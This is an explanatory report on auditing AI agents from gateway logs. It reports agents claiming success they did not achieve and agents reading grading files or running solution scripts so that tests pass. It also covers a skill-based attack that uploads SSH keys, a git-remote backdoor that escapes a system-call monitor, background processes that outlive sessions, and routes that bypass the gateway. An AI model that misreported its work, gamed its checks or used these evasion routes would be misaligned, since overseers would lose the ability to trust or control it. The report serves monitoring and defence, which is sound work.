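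Software can do some of this reading. Yang and colleagues built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that compares each claim in a report with the session's records. It caught 87% of the claims that human annotators had marked as unfaithful, and 91% of its alarms matched the annotators' judgment. "Unfaithful" here means unsupported by the records, so an unfaithful claim can still be true. One agent reported that the command `npm install`, which installs a project's dependencies, had created a file named `package-lock.json`. The file had not existed before, the command succeeded, and the command normally creates that file. The annotators accepted the claim, but the detector challenged it because nobody had looked for the file afterwards. Both judgments are defensible, and they differ over how much one may infer about an effect from a request and a result. The annotators couldn't decide on another 56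 of the challenged claims because the records did not establish the state of the work.

Agents often fail a task even after running tests and seeing them pass. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) found that, across ten models, 59% of failed requests followed a clean test run by the agent, ranging from 47% to 77% by model. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), which has agents extend their own code over many steps, gives a reason. Agents tend to stop once the tests they can see pass, and the tests they write themselves repeat their misreading of the task. In one web-layout task, a Claude Fable 5.1 agent passed all the public tests despite getting a feature wrong. Only 2 of the public tests covered that feature, compared with 22 of the hidden tests.

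In *Multi-step SWE*, agents reported a step as complete, with no shortcomings, in 73% of the steps that passed and 52% of the steps that failed. If half of all steps fail, such a report raises the estimated chance that a step passed from 50% to about 58%.

Measuring the gap between what an agent reports and what it actually changed requires checking the system it was supposed to change. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, used recorded test sessions in which agents worked as customer-service staff and the test software checked the final state of a database. In an airline setting, 45% of the failed sessions ended with the agent claiming success, for example by saying it had processed a refund when the database contained none. The figure was 47% in a retail setting and 3% in a telecoms setting, where the simulated customer could check the state of the system independently.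 Advani thinks the independent check may explain the difference, though one setting isn't enough to show it.

He then gave five language models the customer-service transcripts, which contain about what a complete payload log would, and asked whether the agent had completed the task. The models' best score was 0.65, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 means that a judge always ranks a false success as more suspicious than a real one. Adding the full task specification did not improve the score. The judges tended to rate a session as successful when the agent's closing message was confident. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.83 on tasks it had not seen, so the transcripts do contain useful clues, but the classifier was trained on sessions whose outcomes were already known from the database.

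## What happens inside a single tool call

In model call 3 of the test-repair session, the model asked to run `run_tests.sh`, and the harness reported "14 passed". The script on the developer's laptop might have looked like this:

```sh
pip install -r requirements.txt > /dev/null
rm -rf build/
python3 load_sample_data.py > /dev/null
pytest -q tests/ | tail -n 1
curl -s -d @results.json https://metrics.example.net/runs > /dev/null
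```

These five lines install packages from the internet, delete a folder, fill a database, run the tests and send the results to another server. Some of the programs also start others. For example, an installer such as `pip` can run code that comes with the packages. The developer may want all of this to happen, but the script discards all output except the test summary, so the gateway's log would look the same if the script had only run the tests.

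The number of tool-call requests is therefore a poor measure of the number of actions. *AgentCanary* (2026), a framework for testing agent security, attaches records of processes, file changes and network traffic to each tool call, because a record that the agent used a tool doesn't show what effect the call had.

Agents do much of their work through the shell, the program that runs typed commands. In *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code with two open-weight models, Gemma and Qwen, on five sets of tasks. In a set that tests command-line work, between 53.2% and 79.5% of tool calls went to Bash, Claude Code's shell tool. The tool's name reveals little about what the agent did with it. On one set of data-analysis tasks, Gemma, run without reasoning, used `grep`, which only reads and searches text, for 54.7% of its shell commands. On the same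 tasks, Qwen ran Python for more than a third of its commands, and a Python program can do almost anything the user's account allows.

### Code in the request and code on the disk

What a log reader can learn about a command depends largely on where its code came from.

| Where the code was | What a payload log contains |
|---|---|
| In the command itself | The code and the reported output |
| In a script that the model wrote earlier in the session | The code, in the earlier request, and the reported output |
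| In a script that the agent displayed before running it | The part the agent displayed, and the reported output |
| In a script that the agent ran without displaying it | The script's name, its arguments and the reported output |
| In a program that a script downloaded | At most, whatever the script printed about it |

A shell command can contain a whole Python program, and the gateway receives every line of it. If the program is already on disk, the gateway receives it only if the agent displays it, for example with `cat`. Even then, the harness may shorten the output if the file is long, or another process may change the file before the program runs.

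Agent skills make the second situation common. A skill is a folder of instructions, and often scripts, that an agent can load for a particular kind of task. Anthropic's *Agent Skills* explains that Claude reads the instructions when a task calls for them and runs the scripts through the shell, but that "the script code itself never enters context"; only the output does. This saves tokens, but it also means that if Claude runs a skill script named `validate_form.py`, the log may contain little more than the command and "Validation passed".

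The risk depends on where the skill runs. On Anthropic's API, the container that runs skills has no network access. In Claude Code, a skill can use the network like any other program on the user's computer. Anthropic advises users to inspect every file in a skill and to treat adding a skill like installing software. An investigator can also inspect the files afterwards, if the organisation kept the version the agent ran.

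### What AgentSpy recorded

*AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) recorded agents' actions using software outside the agents. Each task runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Linux's audit software logs the system calls made by the agent and by every program it starts. System calls are a program's requests to the operating system, for example to open a file, start another program or connect to a host. A separate tool logs the network traffic and supplies the hosts' names.

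The record leaves out very frequent system calls, including most operations on files that are already open. It can show that a program opened a file, but generally not what the program read there. A tool's work may also be hard to tell from the harness's own. *AgentLens* (2026) found that some agent frameworks run tools inside their own process, while others start new processes for them. If the harness and the tool share a process, the process number in the record cannot distinguish their system calls.

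Bühler and colleagues used 77 tasks from SkillsBench, a benchmark whose tasks come with skills and automatic tests. They ran each task three times with each of three models (GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.3 Flash), always with Codex as the harness. They could then compare the system calls with Codex's trajectory, its step-by-step log of reasoning, tool-call requests and results. Like a gateway's payload log, a trajectory includes a tool call's command and output, but not what the command set off.

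In one task, the agent had to find the invented entries in a bibliography. GLM-5.3 Flash wrote a short Python loop that looked up titles in Crossref, a register of scholarly publications. The trajectory contains this loop as a single action, but the system calls show 35 connections to Crossref for seven titles.

A reader of a payload log could tell from the code which service the agent consulted, but not how many connections the program made. In the three runs of this task with GLM-5.3 Flash, the program made 145, 125 and 165 connections to Crossref. All three totals are multiples of five, so each look-up probably makes five connection calls, and the loop probably looked up each title once rather than retrying.

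A system-call record can also show that a script did very little. Later in the same run, the agent started a Google Scholar search script from the skill and got an error message. The trajectory contains the command and the error, but the system calls also show that the script read its own file, contacted no host and opened none of the task's files.

Bühler and colleagues constructed a worst-case example. They added an instruction to the bibliography skill telling the agent to refresh a "metadata cache" with a script named `sync_cache.sh`. The script uploads the user's private SSH keys, which give access to other computers, and then runs the check that the user expects. The trajectory records one shell command that finished successfully, but the system calls show the program `curl` opening a private key and connecting to `drop.example.net`.

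A gateway's payload log would also include the skill's instruction, because the agent has to read it, but the instruction mentions only a cache. Unless the script printed something about the upload, the log would look like that of a harmless update. The system calls don't include the bytes that left the machine either, so theft is still an inference, but a program opening a private key and then contacting an unknown host is strong evidence of it.

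### Behaviour behind passing tests

Bühler and colleagues also asked what AgentSpy could reveal about agents that had solved their tasks. They kept the 88 combinations of task and model in which all three runs passed the tests, of which 40 used GPT-5.6 Terra, 27 used DeepSeek V4 Flash and 21 used GLM-5.3 Flash. Two of the researchers inspected the AgentSpy report for each combination and flagged the combination if at least one of its three runs showed the behaviour in question.

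| Behaviour in at least one run | Combinations out of 88 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Activity unrelated to the task | 16 | 18% |
| Reading the grading files (already counted among the 16) | 6 | 7% |
| Reaching the result without the skills' guidance | 15 | 17% |

All six cases in which an agent read the grading files involved DeepSeek V4 Flash. In two combinations using that model, the agent ran the benchmark's solution script instead of working out the answer. The tests could not detect this because they check only the final result.

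These percentages come from AgentSpy's comparison with outcome tests, not with people or software reading the trajectory, so they do not measure what a transcript reader would miss. A careful reader would probably have caught some of the cases. For instance, when GLM-5.3 Flash searched the web during the bibliography task, the trajectory contained the `curl` commands to Bing and DuckDuckGo. The two assessors read the trajectory when they couldn't tell what an agent was trying to do.

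The label "unrelated" is also debatable. Bühler and colleagues applied it to that web search because the task had not asked for one. But the agent was looking for titles it had failed to confirm in Crossref, which is arguably still part of checking a citation. Reading the grading files is much harder to defend.

In the same experiments, the agent using GPT-5.6 Terra contacted no host except the model provider in any of the three runs for 46 of the 77 tasks. A network proxy would have recorded only the model traffic for those tasks, although the agent was also reading files and running programs on the machine.

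Bühler and colleagues compared the agents' running times with and without the recording for 12 combinations of task and model, and found no significant difference. With ten runs on each side, however, they could have detected only large effects.

### Attacks whose harm comes later

To test whether system calls reveal attacks, Bühler and colleagues took five cases from Skill-Inject, a benchmark of skills with malicious instructions. Each skill included an instruction to run a harmful script. The five scripts represented data theft, data destruction, denial of service (overloading or disabling a system), malware and a backdoor, which gives an attacker a way in later. They ran each case five times with the malicious instruction and five times without it, for 50 runs in all. They used a fourth model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, because it had been especially vulnerable in earlier tests.

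AgentSpy raised an alert if a system call broke one of its fixed rules, which covered reading passwords and keys, changing files outside the agent's workspace, running untrusted programs or gaining extra privileges, and contacting hosts not on an approved list. The agent carried out the attack in 18 of the 25 runs with a malicious instruction. AgentSpy flagged 14 of these 18 and raised no alert in the other 32 runs.

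All four misses were the backdoor. Its script added a "remote", an address to which code can be sent, to Git, the software that tracks versions of the project's code. Adding a remote is normal, the change stayed inside the agent's workspace, and it used no network connection, so it broke none of the rules. The harm would come only when the agent later sent code to the attacker's address.

Suppose that happens a week later, in another session. The gateway might record the command `git push backup`, which sends the code to the remote named `backup`. The remote's address is in Git's settings file, where a script put it during the earlier session. A log reader would see an ordinary request to back up a project. AgentSpy's network rule could catch the connection to an unlisted host, but only if someone were recording the second session too.

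Other actions need no second session. A shell command can start a program in the background and return immediately:

```sh
nohup python3 sync_invoices.py > /dev/null 2>&1 &
```

A command can start a program that keeps running after the command has returned, such as one that copies invoices to another server. The tool result may arrive within a fraction of a second and the session may end a minute later, while the program runs for days. A command can also add a job to the computer's scheduler so that a script runs every night. In both cases, the gateway's log may contain the request that set up the work, but it contains nothing about the later activity, because the program or script doesn't need a model to run.

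An investigator who finds such a request should therefore not assume that the agent's effects ended with the session. A recorder on the computer can also miss later effects if it stops too early. AgentSpy, for example, stops recording before it collects the results of a run. The four missed attacks all used a single script, so they show that delayed harm can escape a system-call monitor, but not how often it does.

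### Code that calls several tools

The scripts so far ran on the computer with the harness. Programmatic tool calling, which came up earlier with OpenAI's hosted tools, works differently. In Anthropic's example, a company wants to know which of 20 employees exceeded their budgets. With ordinary tool calls, the model would need 20 rounds, one per employee. With programmatic tool calling, it writes a script that looks up all 20 and returns only the employees who went over budget.

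The script runs in a container on Anthropic's servers, but the customer's own tools stay with the customer. When the script calls one of them, the following happens:

1. The script pauses, and Anthropic sends the harness a tool-call request. A `caller` field identifies the script that made the call.
2. The harness runs the tool and sends the result back to Anthropic.
3. The script receives the result and continues, without the model reading it.
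4. When the script finishes, the model receives its final output.

The requests and results both cross the gateway, so a payload log can contain all 20 employees' expenses even though the model read only the short list at the end. This is the reverse of the problem with encrypted reasoning, where the log is missing information the model had. If the model later overlooks something in those expenses, the log does not prove that the model ever saw it. Similarly, 20 tool-call requests do not mean that the model made 20 decisions, because the script also makes calls. The `caller` field distinguishes the script's calls from those the model made directly.

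OpenAI's version gives a log reader similar clues, since the response contains the program's text and an identifier links each call to the program. The program can reach outside systems only through the tools in the request, so it is easier to follow than a script on a laptop. But those tools may include a shell, and a shell command can start a script that the gateway has never received. OpenAI recommends direct tool calls by default for actions that change something or need approval.

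Amazon's version can leave much less evidence. AWS's *Programmatic Tool Calling Pattern with AgentCore Code Interpreter* describes loading the tool functions into the container before the model writes its code. The code can then call three tools inside the container, so one code execution replaces three exchanges with the model. The gateway receives the code and its final output, but it receives the individual tool results only if the code prints them. An investigator therefore has to find out where the functions ran, which the name "programmatic tool calling" doesn't show.

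Containers can also carry information from one request to the next. Anthropic's containers last up to 30 days, and the company notes that Python variables can persist when a harness reuses a container. A later program might consist of `send_reminders(customers)`, with the list of customers left over from an earlier request. If the log lacks that request, someone who reads the whole program still can't tell who was supposed to get a reminder.

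Potential savings are a reason to expect more programmatic tool calls. On a test with 75 project-management tools, Anthropic found that they cut billed input tokens by about 38% with no loss of accuracy. But in customer-service tests where each turn needed only one or two calls, they raised costs by about 8%.

### Browser actions

A browser agent typically receives a web page as a screenshot or as text in which each element, such as a button, has a number. The model then requests a click at certain coordinates or on a numbered element, for example `click [1582]`. *ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng et al., 2025) points out that the same click command may open an email or delete it, depending on what is at that position. If the payload log includes the page's text, a reader can look up element 1582. If the agent used screenshots, the reader needs those images too, because without them the log contains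 only coordinates.

The number of requests is an unreliable measure of how many actions an agent took. One run in *Building Browser Agents* (2025) had 43 actions in 23 browser calls because some calls combined several clicks or other actions.

Even a log with the full page representation may not show everything a click did. Many agents read the accessibility tree, a description of the page that browsers produce for screen readers. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) notes that hidden form fields do not appear in this tree, although the browser sends them with the rest of the form. A log might show that the agent entered a name and pressed "Submit", while the website also received a discount code or a tracking number from a hidden field.

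Most web pages also include scripts from third parties, such as advertisers, that can add or change parts of the page while it loads. According to Iqbal, 92% of web pages include third parties, and the median site among the thousand most popular includes 66 of them. Iqbal examined 1,270 real pages and found that a browser's standard method attributed 58.7% of the elements from third parties to the website itself. So even if a log identifies the button that the agent pressed, it may not show whether the website or a third party added it.

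The page can also change after the harness captures it but before the harness clicks. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) lists scripts, timers, animations and network updates as causes, and notes that browsers currently give an outside agent no way to check a page and act on it in a single step. If an advertisement loads at the top of the page in that interval and pushes everything down, the click could land on "Confirm" even though the screenshot in the log shows "Cancel" at those coordinates.

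Because clicks are ambiguous, Meng and colleagues check the HTTP requests that the browser sends to the website. Their browser extension can recognise, for instance, a request that adds an SSH key to a GitLab account, whichever buttons the agent clicked. In an early experiment, they blocked an agent from opening Hacker News directly, and it reached the site through a DuckDuckGo search instead. A rule on the request itself would cover both routes. But the extension needs a list of what each site's requests do, and the researchers hope that website owners will provide it.

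*Web Agents Should Use Typed Actions Instead of Click-Based Browsing* (Jiang, Xi and colleagues, 2026) proposes that agents call named functions with defined inputs and outputs instead of clicking. A gateway's log could then contain `delete_email` and the email's identifier, which are much easier to audit than a pair of coordinates. The log would still contain only a request and a reported result, and agents would still need clicks on sites that offered no such functions.

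### Time between model calls

The share of an agent's running time spent on tools gives some idea of how much of a session passes without model traffic. Yuan and colleagues measured this share by sending Claude Code's requests through their own gateway. Across their models and task sets, tools took 2% to 29% of the running time, and model calls took the rest. The tool share was highest for general research questions, where the agents often searched the web and fetched pages.

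*AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that tools took a somewhat larger share of the time in 144 runs of coding tasks with Claude Code. Excluding container and agent startup, the share averaged 19.8% with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 34.9% with GLM-4.7-Flash, and it ranged from 0% to 86% in individual runs. Running tests took up most of the shell time with Haiku, and more of it than any other activity with GLM. The share also depends on the model's speed, because a slower model lowers it even if the tools do the same work.

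Some of this tool time involves model calls. Both studies count a task handed to a second agent as a tool call by the first, and the second agent also calls a model. Such delegated work made up 17.3% of tool time in Zheng and colleagues' runs with Haiku. A gateway could relay the second agent's model calls, so the percentages may overstate how long the gateway had no traffic.

The duration of a tool call is a poor measure of what an agent can do unobserved. In *AgentLens*, the median `grep` command took 2.9 milliseconds and the median Python command 40.7 milliseconds. An agent can delete a small folder just as quickly, while a test suite may run for ten minutes without changing anything that matters to the user.

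## Calls that never reach the gateway and calls that cannot be connected

In the test-repair session, all four model calls went through the company's gateway, and the log contained nothing else. In practice, some agents call models without going through the gateway, and the log mixes calls from many sessions.

The strongest inference a reader can draw from a log is that an agent did not request something. Both problems weaken that inference, because the request may be in a call that bypassed the gateway or in one that the reader assigned to a different session.

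### Routes around the gateway

A harness uses the gateway only while its address setting points there. Canale and Soulis (2026) point out in *Detecting Shadow AI* that most agents let the user change the route with a single environment variable, a setting that programs read when they start. If the developer pointed her harness at the provider's own address and gave it a different key, the agent could repair the test as before and the gateway would log nothing. The key might be her own or come from an old company project. Claude Code also accepts a sign-in token instead of a key, so she could use a personal subscription.

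Sign-in tokens can cause gaps even where everyone wants full coverage. *SAM's Journal*, a blog that SAM, a bot that manages coding agents, writes about its own code, gives an example. Calls on the project's key went through a gateway, but when users supplied their own keys, agents could contact the provider directly and that usage was no longer visible. A later change sent those calls through the gateway too, except those using Claude Code's sign-in tokens, which the new route could not forward. Sessions that use these tokens still bypass the gateway.

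A model that runs on the developer's laptop leaves even less evidence. Programs such as Ollama and LM Studio serve open-weight models to other software on the same computer. These calls never leave the machine, so a network proxy can't record them either.

The gateway also cannot observe agents on a software vendor's servers, because neither the harness nor the model is on the company's side. Employees build such agents inside project trackers, customer databases and automation services. Help Net Security's *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (2026) reports data from Nudge Security, which tracks AI tools for its customers. Among organisations with at least one agent, the median had seven, and the agents ran on 15 platforms. Many connections between AI tools and company data were created when an employee clicked "allow". The data then moves between cloud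 services without crossing the company's network or its gateway.

The hardest gap to notice occurs when a tool calls a model itself during a session that uses the gateway. Suppose `run_tests.sh` uses a key stored in the script to send any failures to a second model for a summary. The gateway would log the request to run the script and the reported result, but not the script's call to the second model. An approved agent can also write an automation that calls a model and leave it running. Canale and Soulis argue that unapproved software could multiply this way, though they know of no measurement of how often agents create other agents.

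### How common unapproved use is

The best recent survey is Deloitte's, which covered 25,000 UK workers. ITPro's *Workers are so keen on using AI at work that they're paying* reports that 63% had used generative AI for work and 31% were using it without their employer's knowledge. TechRadar's *I've just done about 2 weeks' work in an hour* describes the 31% as a share of generative AI users, which would make it about a fifth of all workers.

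Other surveys give much higher numbers. Microsoft found that 71% of UK employees had used AI tools their employer had not approved, a figure that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre repeated in September 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks*. The surveys asked different questions, though. An employer may know that staff use a tool it never approved, and someone who tried such a tool once may not use it now. Some of this use is deliberate. Half of the 1,005 US workers in a Zapier survey had ignored their workplace's AI restrictions, according to Boston 25 News' *79% of workers have entered sensitive info like logins into AI*.

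None of these percentages measures how many agents bypass a gateway. In Deloitte's survey, the most common uses were searching for information and drafting emails, which people mostly do in a chatbot. Data on agents come from vendors. Canale and Soulis cite one vendor's study of nearly 10,000 developer environments, in which 43% of developers ran two or more AI coding environments. Calls from these tools probably take more than one route, but this figure doesn't show how many of the tools were unapproved. The same vendor estimates that security teams see about a third of their organisation's AI use. That estimate is based on customers who bought a product for finding hidden AI, so it may not apply to other companies.

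### Comparing the provider's bill with the log

An organisation can measure some of the traffic that bypasses its gateway by comparing a provider's bill with the gateway's log. Suppose a provider billed for 1,000 million tokens in September, and the gateway logged 820 million for that provider. The log is missing 180 million tokens, or 18% of the billed total. If the gateway logged everything it relayed, those tokens never passed through it.

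The gateway's total and the provider's total have to count the same thing. Counting reasoning tokens twice, for example, raises the gateway's total and hides part of the gap. A gateway may also answer some requests from a cache of earlier responses. If 30 million of the 820 million tokens came from that cache, the provider never billed them, and the real shortfall is 210 million. Lost log records make the gap look larger, because calls that passed through the gateway then appear to have bypassed it.

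Breaking the bill down by key helps explain why tokens are missing from the gateway's log. Tokens billed to any key other than the gateway's bypassed the gateway. If the missing tokens were billed to the gateway's key, either the gateway failed to log them or someone else has a copy of the key.

The 18% is also a share of tokens, not of actions. At Cloudflare's average of about 12,000 tokens per request, 180 million tokens would be about 15,000 requests, which could come from thousands of short questions or a few hundred long agent sessions.

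The check is blind to most of the routes described above:

| Route to the model | Does the billing check find it? |
|---|---|
| The organisation's own account with this provider, without the gateway | Yes |
| An employee's own key or subscription | No, because the employee gets the bill |
| Another provider, or a reseller such as OpenRouter | Only if the organisation has that company's bill and checks it too |
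| A model on the laptop | No, because there is no bill |
| An agent on a software vendor's servers | No, if the vendor pays the provider |
| A tool that calls its own model | Only if the tool uses the organisation's account |

Totals that match exactly are therefore weak evidence of full coverage. The organisation also has to know which bills it receives. Of the 116 UK business leaders in a KPMG (2026) survey, 42% had only partial visibility into their AI spending.

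Some of the other routes leave traces on laptops, but an agent there can look like ordinary software. For example, `npm install` holds connections to remote services and runs commands, as an agent does. Canale and Soulis built a Windows detector that also checks whether a program contacts a service on a list of known model services. They tested it on one computer, in five rounds, with 12 artificial agents, 3 other AI components and 9 ordinary workloads. It detected every agent in most runs and raised no alarm about ordinary programs built to behave like agents. But it takes snapshots rather than watching continuously, and an agent that worked intermittently appeared in only about one scan in three.

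### Grouping calls into sessions

Even if every call reached the gateway, someone reading the log would still see only separate calls. *Talaria* (2026), a paper about the servers that run models, examined 445 agent runs on a set of coding tasks. The runs produced 7,386 model calls, or about 17 per run. On a server that handles each request separately, one task appears as many unrelated requests.

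The easiest solution is for the harness to send a session identifier with every call and for the gateway to log it. The SAM project does something similar by putting a token for each workspace into the address that the agent calls. A workspace can host more than one session, however, so this token may group calls from different sessions. If a harness creates a new identifier after every restart, calls that belong together are logged under different identifiers.

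Without an identifier, a reader can use the habit of resending history. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SMetric*, did this for two hours of traffic from a commercial coding-agent service. They linked a request to an earlier one if three conditions held:

- Both came from the same user ID.
- The later request was exactly one turn further into its conversation.
- The later request began with the whole text of the earlier one.

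Consider three invented calls from one developer's key, all made with the same harness.

| Call | Time | Turn | Text of the request, in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10:02 | 1 | Instructions; "The test for invoice totals fails. Repair it." |
| B | 10:03 | 1 | Instructions; "Write the release notes." |
| C | 10:04 | 2 | Instructions; "The test for invoice totals fails. Repair it."; request to read `total.py`; the file's text |

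Call C is one turn ahead of both A and B, so by turn number it could follow either. C begins with everything in A, but it matches B only through the instructions, after which the tasks differ. A and C therefore belong to one session and B starts another, even though B arrived immediately before C. The shared instructions don't link B to C, because every session with this harness starts with them.

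Wang and colleagues did the matching without any readable prompts. Their data had a hash in place of each block of 512 tokens. A hash is a short code that is always the same for the same text. A gateway could add such hashes to a metadata log and link calls without keeping the prompts.

*Talaria* gives some idea of how often calls can be linked this way. Of 5,270 follow-up calls, 96.8% reused more than half of the previous call's opening text. Wang and colleagues' rule requires all of it to be reused, so at least 3.2% of these links would fail. At that rate, there would be about one break for every two sessions of 17 calls, since each session has 16 links.

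The requests contained no session identifiers, so Wang and colleagues could not check their reconstructed sessions against them. Those sessions averaged 2.3 turns, compared with 33 in a set of Codex sessions from a coding benchmark. They may be shorter because real users ask short questions or because the data covered only two hours, but the reconstruction could also have failed to link requests from the same session.

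### Where the matching fails

Matching fails most obviously when the harness changes the history. *HiState* (2026) describes harnesses that cut the middle out of a long earlier message, and users who return to an earlier turn and revise it. In both cases the new request matches the old one only up to the change. If the test-repair harness replaced the text of `total.py` with "[file omitted]" before model call 4, the match with call 3 would end before the edit request. A reader could accept partial matches, but might then merge two sessions that only started alike.

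Compaction removes even more of the shared text. A payload log can often still connect the calls before and after it, because the summary in one response reappears in the next request. This also works for an encrypted summary if the harness returns it unchanged, because the two strings can be compared without decrypting them.

Some harnesses never send the full history. *The Hidden Footprint* (2026) placed a logging proxy between six agent frameworks and their model providers and recorded 194 calls. One framework, Agno, sent only a limited window of past runs with each request. The window can start in the middle of the conversation, so a reader of the log has to search the whole earlier history for the same sequence of messages, not just its beginning.

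A main agent can hand part of its work to subagents, whose calls may be hard to connect to the main session. A subagent that starts afresh has its own instructions and a new task, so its first request does not continue the main session's conversation. If the main agent in the test-repair session had told a subagent to run the tests, the main session's calls would contain no request to run `run_tests.sh`. A reader who had not connected the subagent's calls to that session could wrongly conclude that nobody ran the tests. A payload log links the subagent's calls to the main session through the task's wording, which appears in both the main agent's tool-call request and the subagent's first request. A metadata log offers only the shared key and the timing.

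Other subagents inherit the main agent's history. *ServerBench* (2026), which replays coding sessions to test model servers, includes parallel subagent branches with shared context. Several requests may then extend the same earlier request, so the session forms a tree rather than a chain. Anyone who reconstructs the session by assuming that only one call follows each call will either drop branches or put their calls in an order that never happened.

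Agents running in parallel can also send identical first requests. If a company starts 20 agents every night with the same instructions and the same task, every second request matches all 20 first requests. The responses can resolve the ambiguity if the provider makes tool-call identifiers unique, because the identifier in a second request then leads back to exactly one response. Wang and colleagues could not use this method because their data contained no response text.

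When the provider stores the conversation history, the reader cannot link calls by matching their text and has to follow the identifiers of earlier responses instead. In other respects, providers are less able than a gateway to link calls. A provider's user ID may represent a whole organisation, and proxies can hide where a request came from. Anthropic says it cannot link API requests into sessions.

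### From a session to a person

Even a perfectly reconstructed session may not be traceable to the person who started it. If five developers on the billing team share one key, the log can show that a single session edited `total.py`, ran the tests and then asked to delete a folder, but not which developer started it. Giving each developer a separate key narrows this to the key's owner, provided nobody else has used it.

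The owner may not have started the session either. A developer may schedule an agent to run unattended every night on a task that a colleague wrote. The person who wrote the task, the person who set up the agent and the owner of the key can be three different people. An organisation has to decide which of them it holds responsible and record that person when the agent is set up or the session starts.

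Many vendor-hosted agents work with the access of the employee who created them, and Nudge Security warns its customers that "your logs show the employee, not the agent". If a sales manager's agent changes a customer's record, the database may list the manager as the author of the change. The agent may also keep its access after the manager moves to another job.

### Agent identifiers

*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggested attaching agent identifiers to certain outputs, such as purchases, to link an action to an agent and to its user, developer and deployer. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues (2024) developed the idea for individual instances of AI systems. An ID might identify a single chat session with Claude 3, much as a registration number identifies a particular Boeing 747 rather than the aircraft model. They think such IDs are most justified where a system could have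 a large impact, for example by making financial transactions or contacting people.

If every model call carried an ID of this kind, a log reader could tell the 20 nightly agents apart without comparing any text. Someone would also have to keep a record linking each ID to a responsible person. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that IDs could help people respond to incidents and act against one harmful agent without stopping the others, but that attackers could steal them. Investigators who trusted a stolen ID would be worse off than if they had no ID.

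*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes local identifiers, which have meaning only within one domain, from global ones, which anyone on the internet can refer to. A local identifier is enough to group calls in one company's gateway, but connecting those calls to a payment in a bank's records requires an identifier that the bank also receives.

Adoption of agent identity has been uneven since 2024. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Google Cloud gives each agent on its Vertex AI Agent Engine an identity tied to the environment in which it runs, so that an agent cannot reuse stolen credentials. The Cloud Security Alliance and the OpenID Foundation have published frameworks for agent identity, and the OpenID Foundation argues that agents should stop acting as if they were the user. *AI Identity* (2026),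 a survey of standards, finds that standards bodies have mostly treated agents as workloads (running programs) rather than as users. Identifying the program helps a server decide whether to accept a connection, but it does not establish who gave the program a task.

*AICID* (2026), a prototype for scientific publishing, does include the person. It gives an AI system that contributes to research a lasting identifier and a public record of its base model and human operator. Because the identifier stays the same across sessions, it would help more with attributing a paper than with reconstructing how an agent wrote it.

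Agents still rarely identify themselves to websites. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found that only seven of the 30 agents it examined published both a stable name for their web requests and the network addresses they send them from. Six explicitly presented themselves as something like an ordinary Chrome browser. Even an agent that identifies itself clearly to websites may be anonymous in a gateway's log, because the gateway receives that name only if the harness also includes it in the model calls.

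## What can be measured from model traffic alone

Even with missing calls and unlinked sessions, someone with a gateway's log can measure things such as the number of responses that ended in a tool-call request or the average prompt length. Researchers at OpenRouter and Anthropic have each done this with traffic from many organisations. OpenRouter's study used only metadata, while Anthropic's used the text of the calls. Both groups also draw conclusions about what agents do, but the traffic is much weaker evidence for those conclusions.

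### OpenRouter's 100 trillion tokens

Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), in *State of AI*, analysed records of billions of requests sent through OpenRouter's gateway, totalling over 100 trillion tokens. Some of the researchers work at OpenRouter and the others at a16z, a venture capital firm. Most of their results cover November 2024 to November 2025. They had no access to the text of prompts or responses, but each record gave the time, model, provider and token counts, and details such as whether the request used tool-calling features.

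The paper argues from these records that "agentic inference" is becoming the norm, meaning that developers increasingly use models as parts of agents rather than for single answers. The records offered no direct way to identify agents, so the paper relies on indirect signs.

| Sign | Earlier | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens handled by reasoning models | Negligible | Over 50% |
| Average prompt | About 1,500 tokens | Over 6,000 tokens |
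| Average response | About 150 tokens | About 400 tokens |
| Share of tokens in programming requests | About 11% | Over 50% |

They also found that requests ending in a tool call accounted for a growing share of tokens, but they show this only in a chart and give no number in the text.

The figure for reasoning models is the weakest of these signs. It counts every token that such a model handled, so even a request for a cake recipe adds to it. GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 all came out in 2025, and a customer who switched to one of them from an older model could have raised the figure without working any differently.

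Prompt length is better evidence, because a harness that resends the history produces long prompts, but so does a person who pastes in a contract and asks for a summary. The study's average prompt length is also higher than its average for a prompt and response combined, which was just over 5,400 tokens in late 2025, so the two averages must cover different weeks or different requests.

The programming share depends on topic labels from an automatic classifier, which OpenRouter ran on about 0.25% of prompts. The researchers received only the resulting categories. The sample is large, since 0.25% of a billion requests is 2.5 million, but the classifier reads at most the first 1,000 characters. Programming requests routinely exceed 20,000 tokens, or very roughly 80,000 characters, so it may read little more than 1% of one. If it starts at the top of an agent's request, it reads the harness's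 standing instructions and may never reach the user's task. If a lawyer used a coding agent to sort contracts, the request could then be labeled as programming.

Customers also had to agree to the classification in return for a discount, and those who care most about confidentiality probably declined. Aubakirova and colleagues date the 11% to early 2025, but they say that consistent labels began only in the middle of that year. Programming use very likely grew a lot, but the 11% starting figure is doubtful.

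### What a tool-call ending counts

A tool-call stop reason shows only that the model requested a tool call. It arrives with the model's response, before the harness can run anything. In the test-repair session, model call 2 ends with `tool_calls` whether the harness then edits `total.py`, the developer refuses the edit or the laptop's battery dies. Aubakirova and colleagues used the stop reason to identify tool use, but they overstate what it shows when they interpret a tool-call code as meaning that "a tool was actually invoked" and describe their measure as one of successful invocations.

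The measure can also miss tools that did run. If the provider runs a web search on its own servers and the model then writes its answer, the response can end like any finished message.

Newer figures come from a talk by Chris Clark, OpenRouter's chief operating officer. SaaStr's *Agents just passed humans in token usage*, available by June 2026, reports that for one leading family of models, about 55% of requests offered tools, the model used them in 83% of those requests, and 46% of responses ended in a tool call. The last number is the product of the other two (0.55 × 0.83 ≈ 0.46), so it doesn't independently confirm them. "Used" again means the model asked for a tool.

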